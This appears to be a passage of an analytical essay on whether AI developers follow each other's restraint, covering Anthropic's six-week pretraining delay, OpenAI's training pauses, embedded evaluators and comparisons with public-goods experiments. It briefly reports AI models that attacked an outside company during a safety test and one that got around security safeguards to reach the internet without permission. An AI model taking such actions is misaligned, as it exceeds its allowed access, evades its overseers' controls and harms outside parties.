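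Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 technical staff from improving models' capabilities to safety projects, after moving dozens in the preceding months, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). The company would extend the delay if the work wasn't good enough by January. Lotz reported that when a model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on making later models more capable.

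The appendix probably didn't require any of this. For it to do so, Anthropic would have had to show clearly that no competitor was close or that all close competitors were safe. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that makes the first condition unlikely. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He attributes the delay to a higher standard that Anthropic had recently set itself, and says that no security or safety incident prompted it.

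The six-week delay may have had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay applies to one pretraining run, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

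Anthropic's 14-day wait, which it has adopted only as an experiment, could matter more because it slows the use of each new model to build the next. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects this to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

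The estimate of two or three days also matters for judging how much Anthropic gave up. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead, but if research continues and the delay hardly slows the arrival of new capabilities, the company may lose far less than six weeks of its technical lead. The commercial loss could still be larger, since a product that comes out six weeks late loses six weeks of sales. Slowing progress also wasn't the only purpose. A delay that does little to slow the industry could still be worthwhile if it makes the model safer or keeps thieves from stealing it.

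Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees. He would have the United States lead by pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would withdraw the pause and resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

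### How OpenAI and others responded

By 5 December, no rival had publicly announced a matching delay. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published one by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI's proposals would need other companies' agreement, whereas Anthropic's delay had already begun.

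Five days is too short for a fair test, because a company can't sensibly replan a training run that quickly, whereas a follower in a laboratory experiment decides within seconds. OpenAI had also restrained itself earlier in the year.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down. In July, during a safety test, OpenAI's models had carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) explains that Critical means, for example, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

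OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced this. One of Anthropic's rivals therefore paused, partly because of a threshold in its own framework, six months after Anthropic had dropped its commitment.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with the position of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who argues that the real danger is concentrating AI in a few companies. One developer was holding back while another pressed on, which came close to the situation Anthropic had said in July had not yet arisen. Even so, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand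 was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The slowdown evidently hadn't driven customers away, although Altman had said it would mainly affect later models.

The clearest example of one developer matching another concerns outside scrutiny. In early September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. Two days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought the shift towards safety would be worth its cost. Lotz adds that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

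| 2026 | Developer | What it did | Apparent reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pause commitment | Rivals, unclear thresholds, lack of regulation |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training | Attack during a test, Astra's capabilities |
| September | Anthropic | Promised to admit embedded evaluators | Its own proposal for pacing AI |
| September | OpenAI | Promised to do the same | Anthropic's example |
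| September | OpenAI | Delayed its most powerful models | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | A higher standard of its own |

Only one row clearly shows a developer following another's example, and it concerns a promise that requires little sacrifice compared with delaying a model. Both of OpenAI's training delays followed incidents with its own models. 刘 notes that Anthropic had also disclosed three incidents during its safety tests in July. Two companies can both become more restrained because the same dangers have alarmed them, just as contributions in a group can rise together without anyone following the leader.

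### Where the laboratory comparison breaks down

The leading AI developers have gone first at different times. Anthropic was first to publish a policy, OpenAI was first to announce a training pause, and Anthropic was first to have embedded evaluators. Experiments in which anyone can volunteer to go first therefore resemble the AI industry more closely than those in which the experimenter assigns one player to lead. In Montpellier, nearly everyone who led once led again, even though leaders earned less than followers. Anthropic's return to restraint in November fits that pattern better than one in which leaders give up for good.

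AI developers are also few and unequal, whereas most players in laboratory experiments have the same endowment and receive the same return from the pot. A developer that is ahead can tolerate a delay more easily than one that is behind, and one with many business customers may gain more from a reputation for safety. Yu and Kocher found that willingness to lead fell among players who got a lower return from the pot but not among those who got a higher one. Developers with little to gain may likewise stop volunteering to lead while others continue, so an industry average would be a poor guide to any one developer's behavior.

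Outsiders can rarely see how careful an AI developer is, whereas players in an experiment see exactly how many tokens the leader gave. 刘 reports that when OpenAI paused, some people online asked how outsiders could check that it had met its own standard. Others suspected that a developer could cite safety to hide a training run that had gone badly. Rivals can hardly match restraint that they can't tell from an excuse. Embedded evaluators could help if rivals trust their reports.

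Some restraint is easier to measure. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If developers published such figures in comparable form, researchers could calculate something like a matching ratio. They would still need to know whether the monitoring worked, since a poor safeguard can also use a lot of computing power.

In laboratory experiments, a leader who gives 20 tokens and gets little back has 20 tokens again in the next round. A developer that falls behind may stay behind, especially if better models help developers build the next ones faster. When falling behind harms a leader, others must match its restraint more closely before restraint is worthwhile. The November delay is a mild case, since Anthropic's other research continued. Stopping completely for a year would use up the whole lead over Chinese developers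 that Amodei describes, and might last longer than the lead over American ones.

Safety can also benefit the developer that invests in it, which makes restraint easier than the standard game suggests. In that game, a player who puts a token in the pot loses part of it unless others respond. By contrast, better security protects a developer's own models from theft, and a well-aligned model is a better product. Amodei says he asks recruits who were drawn by a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls the resulting competition a "race to the top". In such a race, rivals would match Anthropic out of self-interest rather than a wish to be fair.

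The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own experience. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to improve their chances of getting the job, giving other companies a false impression of how much it matters. Recruits and customers also see some safeguards more easily than others. A race to the top may work for a published policy or an outside evaluator but fail for a long delay, which recruits who want to work on the best models might dislike.

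Unlike most laboratory players, developers can talk to one another before acting. In the Barcelona experiment, groups whose leader could send a message sustained much higher contributions than groups that only restarted. But competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. According to Constantin, Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that American developers can coordinate. Agreement would be hard even with a waiver. The Information's *OpenAI's ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get all frontier developers to pace AI together.

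When a leader in a laboratory experiment withdraws by putting fewer tokens in the pot, the group loses the money at once. When Anthropic withdrew its promise, the world lost some assurance about what the company would do later, but its safeguards stayed in place, and by the end of the year it was holding back more than it had under the promise. A company can also keep a promise on paper while holding back less, for instance by quietly lowering the standard it must meet.

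Anthropic's leaders chose the November delay and can reverse it in January. Under the old policy, they would have had to justify resuming without adequate safeguards as a breach or an exception. Now they would mainly have to explain why they had changed their minds. Rivals deciding whether to slow down too therefore have less to rely on, even if Anthropic is now doing more than it ever promised.
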